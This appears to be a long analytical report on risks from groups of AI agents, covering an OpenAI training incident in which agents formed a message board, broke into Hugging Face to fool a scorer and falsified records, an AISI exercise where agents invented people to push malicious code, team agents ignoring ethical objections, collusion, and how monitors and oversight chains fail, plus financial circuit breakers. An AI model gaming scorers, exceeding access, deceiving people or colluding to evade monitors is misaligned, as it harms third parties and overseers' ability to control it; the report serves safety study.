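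The agents in this model choose at the same moment, can't communicate and have the same principal. Communication might let them agree to wait. Different principals would probably make things worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrated this with two nations' AI systems that detect the same threat. Each system gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act, while a system that waits when the other acts gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so what happens depends on what each system expects the other to do. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), by Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, gives somewhat more reason for hope. It shows that in particular cases, designers can make agents defer by choosing the agents' beliefs about which game they are in and how rational the human is.

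### Groups that work around an objection

AI agents can also act less ethically in a group than alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to one agent and to teams of agents built on the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to propose a business strategy, for instance to raise a regional bank's profits. Each situation was modelled on a case where American regulators had penalised a real company. The other two were programming tasks. In one, the software had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

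With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, another AI model rated each proposal's ethics from 1 to 7 by how well it fitted the principles Anthropic has published for its models. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher, partly because they refused more often and a refusal got full marks, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Human raters who looked at 74 proposals also judged the teams' work less ethical, giving teams an average score of 0.38 and single agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

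Transcripts suggest how this happened. A managing agent split the job into parts and often left the ethical constraint out of the instructions for each part. Agents with a broad role raised concerns by email, but the others ignored them, carried on and stopped copying them in. A team can finish a task even if one member refuses to do it, whereas a lone agent's refusal stops the work.

Review by other agents didn't reliably help. One task was to recommend news articles that would get as many views as possible, and false articles tended to get more views. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had itself written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict.

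The result depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task, single agents and teams both behaved better, but the gap stayed at 0.14. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, although GPT-4.1 scored low in both conditions and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the format for working in a team. All these models are well behind the current ones. The study therefore supports the claim that an agent that behaves well alone won't necessarily behave well in a team, but it doesn't show that teams generally behave worse.

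### Whether coordination comes with capability

Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level". The claim about alignment has good support. The agents in the theoretical model all defer when alone, and Opus 4.1 behaved much better alone than in a team. The claim about intelligence is harder to judge, because newer models coordinated better in several of Anthropic's experiments.

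In one Anthropic experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Every game was bad, whichever of five models the agents used and whether or not they were given fixed roles or a chief executive. But the way agents worked together varied greatly by model. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but got few of them accepted, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Mythos Preview belongs to a more capable class of models than Sonnet 5, so more capable models did not always coordinate better.

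Agents in a group can also develop ways of working that they would have no reason to use alone. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and gave them a shared forum where they could divide the work. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately, each assigned an area to search, found 21 using 6.5 million. Much of the difference came from where the agents looked, and within the assigned areas the two methods were about equally efficient. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and the agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

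If Anthropic means that more capable models don't get better at coordinating, its own results count against that conclusion. The best evidence is the 98% truce rate of Mythos 5, which failed to reach a truce in only two or three of its 120 episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end. Mythos 5 also did far better than the other models on the hidden-information task.

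These results don't show that capability was the cause. Mythos 5 may also have had different training, and Sonnet 5's results with shared code suggest that something besides capability matters. The figure also records only how an episode ended. Anthropic points out that Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, and a more capable agent can lock others out faster. On a real company's servers, this might do damage before the agents reach a truce.

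Being good at reaching agreement is not always desirable, since the agents that fixed prices were coordinating very well. Training agents to recognise a pointless fight and make a deal may lead to fewer turf wars but more cartels. The truce rate measures only the effect on turf wars.

Most of these experiments also used copies of one model, in settings that researchers had designed to produce trouble. Real groups will often mix models from different companies. That should make identical mistakes less common, but it could also make truces harder, because an agent may be better at predicting what a copy of itself will do than what a different model will do. Anthropic's 98% figure comes only from Mythos 5 agents interacting with each other, so it is little evidence of how one would fare against a rival company's model.

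## Supervision of many agents by people and by other AI systems

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

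OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but in May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a shared service, and the notes grew into a message board. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Used the board and reached the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI saw an agent doing both |
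| 27 June | Used the board during an ExploitGym run | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the run and the board, and decided not to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it. This wiped the board, although the leaders handling the problem didn't know that it existed |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new board | OpenAI had just restarted its hacking tests |
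| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face noticed an intruder |
| 16–17 July | Were by now attacking OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Another security alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same attack |

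About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and the company has conceded that it should have responded to some of them sooner. The staff who handled the June alert correctly identified the message board without needing to understand a superhuman mind, but that knowledge didn't reach the people who dealt with the failure a week later.

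Hugging Face did better. Its security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped the activity on its servers, as OpenAI acknowledged when it first disclosed the incident. The team stopped the activity two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

OpenAI runs such tests with safeguards deliberately turned off, so that the results reflect everything a model can do. According to Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, it had intentionally disabled monitoring too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a slightly different account, saying that the company's AI monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), "did not run" on these tests. Either way, the incident shows what agents can do without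 supervision and is not evidence that such supervision fails. The ordinary security alarms did go off, however, so the incident does show that people can misjudge an alarm.

It is also weak evidence of how often the agents that customers use would behave like this. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions of its public products.

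### What investigators could reconstruct

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, sent two staff to OpenAI for six days, along with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent one another over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

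The investigators could work out a good deal about why agents attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without doing it. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly believed that OpenAI's automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answer. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The attack gained them nothing, because the scorer didn't check how they had got their answers.

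METR could also see how the group organised itself. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that took on an assignment often split it up and passed parts to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had done work that traced back to that one agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help only the others.

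To check how complete its records were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that it had records for the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. Most of those records had small gaps, and over 7% contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. It thinks more ambitious fakes are unlikely but can't rule them out.

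People eventually understood much of what this group had done and why, but it took them longer than the events themselves. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and the investigators thought it was a stage in some project until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Their inquiry also did not examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR has said a full investigation of such matters could take weeks or months.

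### The British incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. In August, AISI's *Incident Report* described 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

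Agents in separate runs also cooperated. One left public messages offering to collaborate with any agent working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used the accounts.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July and had continued for three days when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. AISI then ended every run within about an hour.

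The maintainer of the software project also refused the malicious code, and AISI found no sign of real-world harm. Human oversight worked here, though the maintainer had to judge only one suspicious request rather than thousands. AISI warns that in several cases success or failure depended solely on someone's vigilance.

### How much people can read and approve

At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read all 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face case. The board was busy for about five days, so five people reading round the clock could just have kept up, and OpenAI could easily afford that.

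But the messages were hard to follow without knowing what each agent was working on, and to know that, a reader needs the transcripts, which record everything an agent thought and did. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each had been only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

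Supervisors don't have to read everything, because behaviour as widespread as this would show up in a sample. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, 6% of them used the board, and a random sample of 50 would include at least one that did about 95% of the time. Even 50 transcripts would take one person more than a year to read in full, but someone who knew what to search for could check them much faster. Sampling works badly for rare dangers. If only one of the 20,000 agents were sabotaging its work, a sample of 50 would include it one time in 400.

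Another approach is to have agents ask permission before they do anything important. If one agent asks 20 times a day, a person can spend two minutes on each request and finish in 40 minutes. With 30 such agents, reviewing their requests at the same pace would take 20 hours a day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper partly written at Hugging Face, calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving requests but stop paying attention to them.

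The paper notes that people make poor reviewers even when they have enough time. Automation bias leads them to accept a system's wrong suggestions, and they are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents tend to trust that an agent will follow its stated plan and that its code is correct if it passes the tests.

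The paper mainly argues that supervising AI systems makes people worse at supervising them. It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an industrial machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are when it fails. If developers train AI agents on people's approvals, careless approvals may also reinforce careless work by the agents.

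The paper proposes adding pauses that make reviewers think, rotating reviewers before they tire, and having them regularly practice doing the work themselves. Much of its evidence comes from earlier kinds of automation and from people working with one AI system, so little of it applies directly to groups of AI systems. The remedies are sensible for someone who makes a few important decisions a day, but they would make the backlog of 600 requests worse because careful reviewers are slower.

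The European Union's AI Act nevertheless requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to interpret and override them and stay alert to automation bias. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, many agents won't count as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

### Plans spread over many agents

A reviewer can carefully check every request and still miss a plan that several agents carry out together. Suppose a manufacturer has three purchasing agents. One buys up the spare stock of a scarce part, another signs an exclusive contract with the only other supplier, and the third offers the part to competitors at four times the price. Together, the agents have cornered the market, but each step is ordinary business, and a different manager might approve each one.

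In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to divide a spying campaign into tasks that each looked harmless, and had given them to separate agents. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent's record separately fails to detect harmful tasks divided in this way. In the Hugging Face case, the agents divided the work themselves, without an outsider directing them, and any one agent's record might show only that it was doing a job another agent had given it.

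The most obvious way to supervise many agents is to have an overseer that can see all their records at once. For a large group, the overseer has to be another AI system, because no person can read that much. It might also understand things that the people it works for don't, but then they need a reason to believe what it reports.

### Debate

Scalable oversight is the name for methods by which people, helped by AI, judge work they couldn't judge unaided. One of the best known is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In outline, it works like this:

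1. A person asks a question that is too hard or too long for them to settle alone.
2. Two AI systems argue for different answers.
3. They take turns, and each can point out mistakes in what the other has said.
4. The person, or a weaker AI system, decides which of them won.
5. Training rewards the winner, so both learn to make arguments that survive an opponent's attack.

Suppose a firm wants to know whether its agent stayed within its instructions during a negotiation that left 400 pages of records. One debater says it did. The other claims that there is a breach in the last 200 pages, then narrows the claim to the first half of those, and so on. If each exchange halves the part in dispute, nine exchanges reduce it to less than a page, which is all the judge has to read.

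Debate works only if defending a false claim is harder than exposing it. That is plausible when the breach is on a single page, but less so when the fault lies in how hundreds of innocent-looking pages fit together, because then no single page settles the dispute. Claims about what a group of agents will do next are even harder to settle, since there is nothing yet to point to. Debate is therefore better suited to finding out what agents have done than to forecasting how they will interact.

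Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). AI debaters argued over questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. These gains are large, but the judges could have understood the story if they had been able to read it. A judge who can't understand the relevant material even after reading it is in a worse position.

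### Chains of overseers

If a single judge is too weak to oversee a system directly, a chain of overseers might bridge the gap. This is called nested scalable oversight:

1. People check a fairly weak system, A, until they trust it.
2. A oversees B, which is slightly more capable. If A's oversight succeeds, people come to trust B.
3. B oversees C, and so on up to the most capable system.

Shorter steps require more links, and every link has to hold. The results below use the Elo formula for chess to show the effect. They treat each act of oversight as a game that the overseer must win, and assume the most capable system is rated 400 points above the first trusted one. In the first column, skill at oversight depends only on these ratings. In the second, checking is easier than cheating, which gives the overseer a 400-point advantage in every game. The numbers are only an illustration.

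| Links in the chain | Success with no advantage | Success with a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

If checking a task is no easier than cheating on it, adding links to a chain of supervision makes oversight worse. If checking is easier, two links are better than one because each step is much less difficult, but four are worse than two because there are more chances to fail.

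Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this properly in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had models of different abilities play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent, and measured how skill at each game rises with general capability. They then calculated how often nested oversight would succeed when the system to be overseen is 400 points more capable than the first overseer:

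| Game | Success of nested oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players must identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, in which one side hides a flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates were lower still for more capable systems. These are simple games, so the percentages don't estimate the chance of controlling a real AI system. The differences between the games are more informative, because they suggest that, at the same gap in capability, an overseer might do fairly well at judging arguments but badly at finding hidden flaws.

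The overseer in each of these games also faces only one opponent. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face case reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. An overseer may therefore be too weak to supervise a group even if it can supervise each member individually.

### AI overseers in 2026

The METR investigation was also a trial of AI oversight. Because there was so much to read, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents go through the records, often with each agent managing many others. They spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says it couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without them.

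It also says that they were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators didn't notice some of these errors for a while. The analysis was hard to check because it was nearly as difficult to read as the records, so some of the original reading burden returned.

The analysis agents also tended to side with the agents they read about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face, with a description that made it look innocent. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had a second analysis agent review the episode, it said the first might have exaggerated how worrying the behaviour was, since other agents on the message board had approved it.

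GPT-5.6 Sol was a strange choice of investigator, because copies of it had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no case in which the model lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed one. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

OpenAI's evidence on AI overseers is more encouraging. It ran its current chain-of-thought monitors on records of the incident and found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, a separate system that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

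OpenAI ran these tests on its own product after using what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors, which may be less good at recognising the next incident. Replaying a known attack also can't show how many false alarms the monitors would raise on an ordinary day. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs and staff spent half an hour on each alarm, the reviews would take 100 hours, and approval fatigue would set in again.

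The monitors also rely on agents writing out their plans in words that people or other models can follow. The agents in this case were very open in their reasoning about trying to cheat. Anderson warns that training agents to work together under tight limits on message length could make their communication harder to interpret.

An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. In June, OpenAI's staff received an alert, investigated and let the run continue. The company now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rule would probably have made more difference on 27 June than a better monitor. OpenAI is also working on automatic halts in case nobody responds.

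### Overseers with the same blind spot

Any single overseer will miss some problems, so developers may want to use several. Suppose three AI overseers examine the same work and each misses 10% of the problems. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given problem 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose half of each overseer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. Then 5% of all problems fall into the blind spot, and no overseer notices them. Each overseer misses about 5.3% of the rest, which brings its total back to 10%. The chance that all three miss a problem is

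0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%, which is 50 times higher than before. Tests of each overseer alone would not reveal the difference.

Adding more overseers of the same kind hardly helps, because even a hundred of them would miss the 5% of problems in their shared blind spot. Adding one overseer that lacks this blind spot and independently misses 10% of problems would cut the share missed from 5% to 0.5%.

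Anderson therefore recommends that monitors come from a different family of models than the agents they watch, which he says is unusual today. That should help, but models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text, and we can't tell how many blind spots they share just from knowing who made them. The correlated failures in experiments, such as the two Claude agents that relied on the same useless check, involved copies of one model, so they don't show how different two models must be to avoid failing in the same way.

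Blind spots can also arise while the systems are running. Anderson thinks that bad ideas could spread from agent to agent, or that something in a shared environment, such as a company's codebase, could lead many agents astray at once. An overseer that reads the same messages and files might be susceptible too. He cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread between agents easy to limit for now, and another by Weckbecker and colleagues on a subtler kind of spread that would be much harder to filter out.

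### Whether overseers would collude

Overseers that share a blind spot miss problems unintentionally. A more troubling possibility is that AI overseers detect a problem but don't report it, because they have more to gain from cooperating with the systems they watch.

The researcher Eric Drexler replied to this worry in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022). He argues that high intelligence doesn't automatically lead to collusion, which requires particular conditions, and that people decide many of the conditions under which AI systems work. People can use many systems with different knowledge and goals, and have some make proposals while others look for faults in those proposals. They can also limit what the systems remember and say to one another, and reward a system for exposing the others.

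The argument has force because a conspiracy fails if any one member reports it. If each of 20 overseers has an independent 20% chance of reporting a problem, the chance that all stay silent is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so no single overseer has to be trustworthy. But if the 20 are copies that always decide alike, that chance is 80%. As with blind spots, the protection comes almost entirely from the differences between the systems. Copies might also collude without communicating, just as they might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

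The Hugging Face incident met almost none of Drexler's conditions. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and they had similar goals, could work for days, and had found a way to communicate. The incident therefore doesn't refute his argument, but it shows that keeping agents from communicating can be hard and that developers don't meet his conditions by default. Using two models wasn't enough to prevent cooperation either, since the GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in. However, both models came from the same company, and the Sol agents had nothing to gain by holding back.

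The agents also disagreed with one another, as Drexler would expect. Some read the message board, judged that the others were doing something wrong and left. One proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and another objected that this would deceive a real person. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. However, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report the group. Drexler's scheme needs dissenters to report what they see, and it would have to give them both a reason and a way to do so.

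Other agents can also persuade a dissenting agent to go along. One agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI believes the agents' habit of working together came from training in which they had a proper tool for collaborating. It is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

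Such training can have side effects. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated market. Anthropic blamed the combination of this training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when both were removed. Anderson also warns against using another AI system as a grader to penalise collusion during training. If undetected collusion still earns a high reward, the agents may learn to hide it better or to collude with the grader.

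## Interaction faster than people can react, and devices that stop it

An alert is no use if the damage is over before anyone can read it. In financial markets, competing firms' programs trade with one another faster than people can follow, and the exchanges keep precise records. Markets therefore provide the best-documented cases of such programs going wrong together and of what can stop them.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

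American share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when they dropped about another 5% in less than five minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was more than 9% below the previous day's close. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the crash briefly erased $1 trillion in value. Most prices recovered within about 15 minutes.

The official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), is by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and for shares. According to its executive summary, the trouble began with one large order to sell E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program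 aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It sold them all in 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

The 9% rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but that day it didn't. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and never hold much for long. They soon resold the contracts, often to each other, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

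A simplified example shows when this feedback becomes dangerous. Suppose the fund sells 1,000 contracts in a minute, each contract changes hands m times in that minute, and nobody trades anything else. The fund's sales in the next minute will be 0.09 × m × 1,000. If m is 5, sales drop to 450. If m is 15, they rise to 1,350, and after five minutes of growth at that rate they reach nearly 4,500. Sales grow whenever m is above 1/0.09, or about 11 trades per contract. The 0.09 is set in the fund's program and m depends on the other traders' habits, so nobody could find the danger by examining either alone.

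In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Offers to buy fell to less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28, an automatic device at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

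A separate crisis occurred in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their programs to pause automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or a catastrophe. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but the same firms normally provided many of the offers to buy, and when they withdrew together, some shares sold for a penny. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and their staff could keep up with only some of the shares. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

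### What remains in dispute

The regulators' staff published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash (SEC, 2010) and the full report on 1 October, almost five months after the crash. Researchers still disagree with parts of the report.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined the records of over 15,000 trading accounts and found that the high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. These traders' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, so they were not going to absorb an order for 75,000. Someone who had studied them beforehand could have described their habits correctly and still not foreseen the crash.

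In 2015 the American government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that these made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders that day. It also reports that he admitted contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers, which is a weaker claim than that he caused the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) argues that he is highly unlikely to have caused it, because orders as far from the current price as his have almost no effect on later prices. It concludes that the fund's order and the nervous market are enough to explain the crash. The paper can't rule out that some programs reacted to Sarao's orders, since outsiders don't have access to those programs.

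The finance researcher Bart Zhou Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the true cause of the flash crash is still not understood. He and Albert Menkveld found that prices for the same shares had drifted apart between exchanges just before the crash. This suggests that the trading that normally links the exchanges had broken down.

The five-second pause may not have caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that some trade reports were reaching the market later and later as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The labels may have reassured traders that the alarming prices were old. The pause may also have been necessary for the labels to appear, in which case both contributed to the recovery.

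If the pause did stop the collapse, it is good evidence against the premise that control requires detailed prediction. Experts needed months to explain the collapse, and the device had no information about who was selling or why. Its designers, like the designer of a fuse, needed to know only what kind of danger it should stop.

### How a circuit breaker works

A circuit breaker is a device that automatically halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. Its designer has to decide what to measure, where to set the limit, which activities to halt, for how long, and how to restart them.

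The Chicago device guards against chains of stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price has fallen to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the device halts trading if a chain of these orders would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points, which was then about 0.6%. During the halt, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. Trading then restarts through the same kind of auction that opens the market each day, without needing an official's approval.

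Such devices also go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose a breaker checks the market every minute of a 390-minute trading day and halts it wrongly in one minute out of 1,000. Over 500 trading days, it will cause 195 false alarms. If there is one real crash, the breaker is worth having only if stopping that crash saves more than the false alarms cost. That is easy if each halt lasts five seconds but much harder if each one closes the market for the day, so long halts need much higher limits than short ones. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the Chicago pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

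### China's four-day circuit breaker

At the start of 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, describes its limits. The table compares them with the Chicago device and with the American market-wide limits given in World Finance's *China scraps its circuit breaker mechanism*.

| Breaker | What it measures | Short halt | Halt for the day |
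|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini futures, 2010 | Price change from a chain of stop orders | 6 points, 5 seconds | None |
| Chinese shares, January 2016 | Change in the CSI 300 share index | 5%, 15 minutes | 7% |
| American shares | Fall in the S&P 500 index | 7% and again at 13% | 20% |

On 4 January 2016 the Chinese index fell 5%, triggering a circuit breaker that paused trading. When trading resumed, investors sold so fast that the index reached the 7% limit in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On 7 January the index reached that limit within one minute of trading resuming, the German broadcaster DW reported. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four days. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) called it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of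 the country's markets.

Brokers said that investors had rushed to sell before the second limit locked them in. This can be reasonable. Suppose an investor loses 1 by selling at once, 3 by being locked in overnight, and nothing by holding on if the market stays open. Selling is then better whenever the chance of closure is above one in three. If most investors expect a closure, they sell and cause it, while if few expect one, most hold on and the market stays open, so both outcomes are equilibria. In this example, a first halt only two percentage points short of the second limit could shift everyone's expectations at once. More capable traders would not solve the problem, because selling is the right choice for anyone who expects the others to sell.

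The rush doesn't prove that the breaker caused the slump, since prices might have kept falling without it. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), a spokesman for the Chinese regulator denies that the breaker was the main reason, though he concedes that it did more harm than good. But traders clearly plan around a breaker they know about, and AI agents that could read the rules for halting them would do the same.

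### What a breaker for AI agents would measure

According to SIPRI, AI laboratories already monitor their agents with "circuit breakers" that call in a person when certain thresholds are crossed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo announced in September 2026, recommends continuous monitoring and automated containment that can respond at the speed of AI systems. The memo draws on lessons from financial markets and came out of a workshop that the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

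A circuit breaker in a market can track the price, which is public and reacts to almost anything that goes wrong. Groups of agents have no single equivalent measure. A breaker for them could count requests per second, money spent, accounts created or data leaving a network. A limit on requests would have caught the agents in Anthropic's experiment that jammed a shared queue by asking for a slot 30 times a second. It would not catch sellers who quietly keep prices high, because they do nothing sudden.

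The measure that triggers a circuit breaker can also be an unreliable signal, as trading volume was for the fund's program in the flash crash. A breaker that counted messages between agents could have a similar problem, since a burst of messages might come from an attack or from agents repairing a fault.

Speed was not the main difficulty in the worst agent incident so far, the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted days. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. An automatic halt would have helped mainly because it doesn't depend on someone interpreting an alert correctly. Trading programs show what could happen if agents become much faster, but in many of today's cases people still have time to intervene.

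A pause may also help agents less than it helped the E-mini market. During those five seconds, some traders decided to buy, and selling pressure eased. If the agents in a network are copies of one model with similar records of events, they may all resume with the plan they had before. The halt would then need to bring in something else, such as new information or a person with authority to settle the matter.

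### Halting agents that belong to rivals

The Chicago exchange could stop all trading in the E-mini because all of it took place there. It refused to complete trades, so it didn't need access to any firm's programs, which could keep running. Whoever runs a marketplace or payment system that agents all use could halt them in the same way. Shares were harder to halt in 2010 because they traded on many exchanges. After the crash, Compliance Week reported, the exchanges proposed rules to pause trading in certain shares that moved 10% or more in five minutes.

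Agents can attack one another's computers over the internet without going through any single operator. Each owner can halt its own agents, but SIPRI found no framework that required or even enabled laboratories to evaluate together what happens when their agents interact. A firm that wanted to agree on a joint halt would first have to work out with its competitors what would justify one.

A side that stops alone can lose more than if it had carried on. Suppose two organisations' cyber agents are attacking each other. If both sides carry on, each loses 5. If both stop, neither loses anything more. If only one stops, it loses 8 because its network is undefended, and the other loses 1. If the other side stops with probability p, a side loses 8(1 − p) on average by stopping and p + 5(1 − p) by carrying on. Both sides want the fight to end, but stopping is the better choice for each only if it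 believes the other is more than 75% likely to stop.

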